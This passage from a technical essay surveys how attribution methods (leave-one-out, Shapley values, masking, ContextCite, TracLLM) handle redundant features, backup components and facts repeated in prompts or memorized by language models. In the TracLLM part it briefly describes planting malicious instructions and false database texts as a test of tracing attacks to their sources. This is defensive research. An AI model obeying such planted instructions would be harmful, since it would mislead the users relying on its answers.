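Low scores for redundant features can do harm when someone acts on them. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, score sentences to decide which to cut from a prompt. They find that leave-one-out gives almost no credit to a supporting sentence that has a duplicate, so a program that drops low-scoring sentences could drop both copies. Shapley values are less prone to this failure, but on the paper's benchmarks leave-one-out could be faster and more effective because it doesn't depend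 on random sampling. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same failure for teams of language-model agents. When every agent had a clone, leave-one-out scores collapsed because the clone could always do the removed agent's work.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests whether attribution methods avoid rewarding duplicated text, and proposes scoring each part of a prompt given the rest. This scoring is suitable for finding evidence that appears nowhere else in the prompt. It is less suitable for checking whether a cited passage supports an answer, because a passage supports an answer just as well when another passage agrees with it.

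In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues built an overdetermined output in a real image classifier by starting with an image of random noise and optimizing two patches until either one alone gave the same class score as both together. They argued that a good attribution method should credit the two patches equally. To test whether methods do this, they measured the correlation across images between the two patches' total credit.

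| Method | Correlation between the two patches' credit |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.68 |

Extremal Perturbation looks for the smallest region that preserves the output, so it tends to keep one of two redundant patches and drop the other. A search for a single sufficient reason does the same with the inputs of the OR network.

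Guided backpropagation's high correlation doesn't make it the best method. In a companion test, it also gave a lot of credit to a patch that had no effect on the output, so it may credit any visible pattern. Correlation is also an indirect measure, because it shows whether the two patches' credit rises and falls together, not whether they get equal credit.

### A feature that stands by

In the OR network, x1 and x2 play identical roles. To get preemption, where one feature produces the output and another stands by, we need a different wiring:

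h = ReLU(x2 − x1)

f = x1 + h

The feature x1 feeds the output directly, while the hidden unit h adds x2 only to the extent that it exceeds x1.

| x1 | x2 | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs match the OR network's in every row. Any criterion that uses only these inputs and outputs must therefore give the same results as before, treating x1 and x2 equally.

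The Halpern-Pearl definition can separate them if we include h in the causal model. At (1, 1), h is 0. If we set x1 to 0 and let h follow its equation, h rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. But if we hold h at 0, the output falls to 0, so x1 is a cause by itself. Setting x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1 whether or not we hold h fixed, so x2 is not a cause. The same procedure shows no such difference in the original OR network, because its hidden unit is also 0 at (1, 1) and holding it there keeps the output at 1 whatever we do to x1 and x2.

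Testing values between 0 and 1 would distinguish the new network from the OR network, but it wouldn't reveal which feature is the backup. The new network, x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), outputs the larger of x1 and x2 for all real inputs. So does x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), but in that network x2 is the cause at (1, 1) and x1 is the backup. Because the two networks compute the same function, no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

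Sundararajan and colleagues' principle of implementation invariance requires the same attributions for both networks, so a method that obeys it can't detect preemption. An auditor who wants to know which feature the network used has to examine its internal computations.

### Backup components inside a network

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation systematically misses redundant causes. The argument concerns a network's internal components, such as neurons, but it also applies to input features. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either is enough to make the network predict the name of a country. If a text contains both kinds of term, disabling one neuron barely changes the prediction, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

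Researchers have found "backup heads" in language models. These are attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job. Mueller expects ablation to find the active head but to miss the backup until the active head is disabled. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. In the network with h, the backup makes up for all of it, so setting x1 to 0 doesn't change the output and simple ablation finds neither feature.

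Mueller considers two replies. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. But a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the overall account of the network. The second is that effects in neural networks are matters of degree, so even a redundant component should have a small effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below some threshold.

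Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination among the components of a large language model, where similar components usually add to one another's effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) has since found strong partial redundancy in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On a sorting task, disabling a single component from one group reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percent, while disabling the whole group reduced it by 43.8 percent. The components had small individual effects, so this isn't strict overdetermination, but a researcher using a 5 percent threshold would have discarded a typical member of the group.

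### Masking one statement of a fact, or all of them

Long documents often state a fact more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied how this repetition affects tests that hide part of a document. One of their questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92 percent, is in a chart on page 7, which the benchmark lists as the evidence. It also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34.

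In the main sample, 19.5 percent of the questions had a copy outside the listed evidence. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one. A language model originally annotated the questions. Two human reviewers then checked 60 questions and found that it had missed some copies, so the true rate may be closer to a third.

For the masking experiment, they gave four models six pages per question and hid either the listed place or every place they had identified. For questions with copies, the six pages always included one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that remained correct:

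| Model | Fact has copies, listed place hidden | Fact has copies, all places hidden | Fact has no copy, listed place hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76 | 20 | 11 |

When a fact appeared in more than one place, 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed place was masked but not when every place was masked. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10 percent of answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model for repeated facts. Some answers stayed correct even under the full mask because the value was still visible in a figure or logo, so these percentages may understate how much the answers depend on the document.

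Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that people easily confuse:

- Region necessity: does the answer change when we remove one region?
- Fact dependence: does it change when we remove every statement of the fact?
- Source attribution: which statement did the model read?

Hiding the listed place tests region necessity, and hiding every place that states the fact tests fact dependence. If two places state the same fact, neither test shows which one the model used. Likewise, changing the inputs to the network with h doesn't show which feature was the backup.

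Confusing region necessity with fact dependence can lead a system to reject correct answers. One proposed safeguard hides the region a model cites, asks the question again, and withholds the answer if it doesn't change. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed place, this safeguard would withhold 86 percent of its correct answers about facts with copies. The same confusion can bias benchmarks. One benchmark that chose its evidence by masking and filtered out ambiguous cases kept 68 percent of the questions without copies but only 37 percent of those with them, so it underrepresents the cases where masking is least reliable.

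In the experiment, copies of a fact also shared credit. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text-only model with 128 random deletions per question. When a fact had copies, the listed passage got about a third of the score it would get without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Together, the copies scored about as much as a passage does when it is the only source.

### Passages that repeat what the model knows

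Hiding every copy of a piece of information in a prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how that knowledge affects attribution scores. They trained three language models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts to compare each model before and after it learned the material. Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts they had held back.

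Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, were applied to the models before and after training. Agreement between the two passage rankings, measured with most weight on the top passages, was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Three of the methods score a passage by how much it changes the answer's probability, and their scores shifted downwards after training. The fourth method uses the model's internal activity, and its scores changed only slightly.

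Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has also learned the fact. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support. But if it measures sensitivity, a lower score may be correct, since the trained model may no longer depend on the passage. A user can't tell from a low score whether the passage was unrelated to the answer or just repeated a fact the model had already learned.

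They also tested whether the scores could show which passages came from the training texts. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages, so removing a passage might have little effect whether or not it came from the training texts. This makes the poor result less surprising.

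Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace information instead of deleting it. They choose a value in the model's answer, usually a date, change it to a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model relied on the passages if it now gives the false value, and on memory if it repeats the original. Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers they could classify came from memory.

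Leave-one-out scores only weakly distinguished between claims the models made from memory and claims from the passages, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Citations didn't help either, because four of the six models attached one to at least 89 percent of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

The measured rate depends on how implausible the false value is. For one model, it was 4.6 percent when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model gave both values and flagged the source as seemingly wrong.

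Substitution can separate two redundant sources because it makes them disagree. It shows which source the model follows when they conflict, which may not be the one it used when they agreed. For example, a model might normally answer from memory and use the passages only when they contradict that memory.

### Ways to find redundant features

The cheapest addition to a removal test is a restoration test, which starts from the baseline and adds one feature at a time. For the small networks, the changes in output are:

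| Test | x1 or x2 in the OR network | x1 or x2 in the AND network | x3 in either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the feature to (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removal misses the OR features and restoration misses the AND features, but the two tests together identify both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the same pattern holds for components inside language models. They found that OR connections typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND connections often join different functions that are all needed. They recommend combining the tests, which *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also proposes.

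For d features, the two tests take only 2d + 2 runs, but they can both miss the same feature. In the earlier lender example, anyone who passes at least two of three checks is approved. An applicant who passes all three is still approved if one pass is removed, and an applicant who passes none is still refused if one pass is added. All three checks therefore score 0 on both tests, although each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

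Removing groups of features can reveal redundancy. Someone who knows where the copies are can remove them together, but testing every possible group takes 2^d runs for d features. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search for the texts in a prompt that led to a language model's answer. It divides the prompt into groups of texts, scores the groups, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them in half and repeats. It can score the groups with Shapley values. Leave-one-out scores would still be unreliable, because when one group is removed, a copy in another group can still support the answer.

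The method also averages only the largest fifth of a text's contributions. In the four-feature example, each copy raises the output by 1 in a third of the orders, so its new score is 1, while x4's stays at 0.4. This corrects the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

In their tests, the researchers planted either five copies of a malicious instruction in a long document or five false texts in a database, then tried to trace the resulting wrong answers to their sources. The ranges cover six datasets:

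| Method | Planted texts found | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13–34% | 19–464 |
| Shapley values | 55–82% | 108–1,043 |
| Each text by itself | 76–87% | 2–5 |
| TracLLM | 77–89% | 96–645 |

Giving the model each text by itself worked almost as well as TracLLM and took about 1 to 2 percent as long. It worked because each planted text was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. This test fails when an answer requires several texts. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie.

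Yuan and colleagues automated the search for copies in documents. A vision-language model writes down the fact in the region under test, looks for other regions that might state it, and checks each one. On three models, hiding all the regions it accepted reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86 percent to 32–38 percent. That reduction was 78 percent as large as the one from hiding every copy the researchers had annotated, though the search found only about half of the pages with copies.

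A simpler rule, which hides every block containing the fact's key words or numbers, removed more of the answers. But it covered three times the area, and many of the blocks it hid were unrelated to the fact. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5 percent of the facts without copies, compared with 3.3 percent for the checked version.

Listing all the sufficient reasons shows which features can replace which, but the list can be very long. For an applicant who passes all 20 of a lender's checks when any 10 are enough, it has 184,756 entries.

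When the redundancy comes from repeated facts, the list of contrastive explanations is shorter than the list of sufficient reasons. Suppose an answer requires three facts, and a document states each of them in four places. Choosing one place for each fact gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sufficient reasons. There are only three contrastive explanations, each made up of the four places that state one fact. These are exactly the sets that one has to hide to test fact dependence. Proving that either list is complete is still infeasible for most real networks, since finding even one minimal set for an image classifier is already hard with current verifiers. Neither list can reveal preemption, because both depend only on the network's inputs and outputs.

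A simpler remedy is to merge copies before scoring them. In the four-feature example, merging x1, x2 and x3 gives the combined feature a score of 1, above x4's 0.4. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as reliable only if, as two features become copies, the explanation computed with both approaches the one computed after merging them.

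Their formal version discards one copy's score before making the comparison. Shapley values then fail in the OR network, because the remaining copy scores 1/2 and the merged feature scores 1. If we added the two copies' scores instead, the totals would match, so the failure here comes from discarding a score rather than from how Shapley values divide the credit.

Merging takes little computation, but someone has to decide which features are copies. Merging also hides which copy the network uses. If a model uses x1 and ignores its copy x2, the result shows only that the merged feature is relevant. Merging is also unsuitable for features that carry different information, even if each is enough for the output. In the loan example, merging contract length with ethnicity would hide the discrimination an auditor is trying to find.
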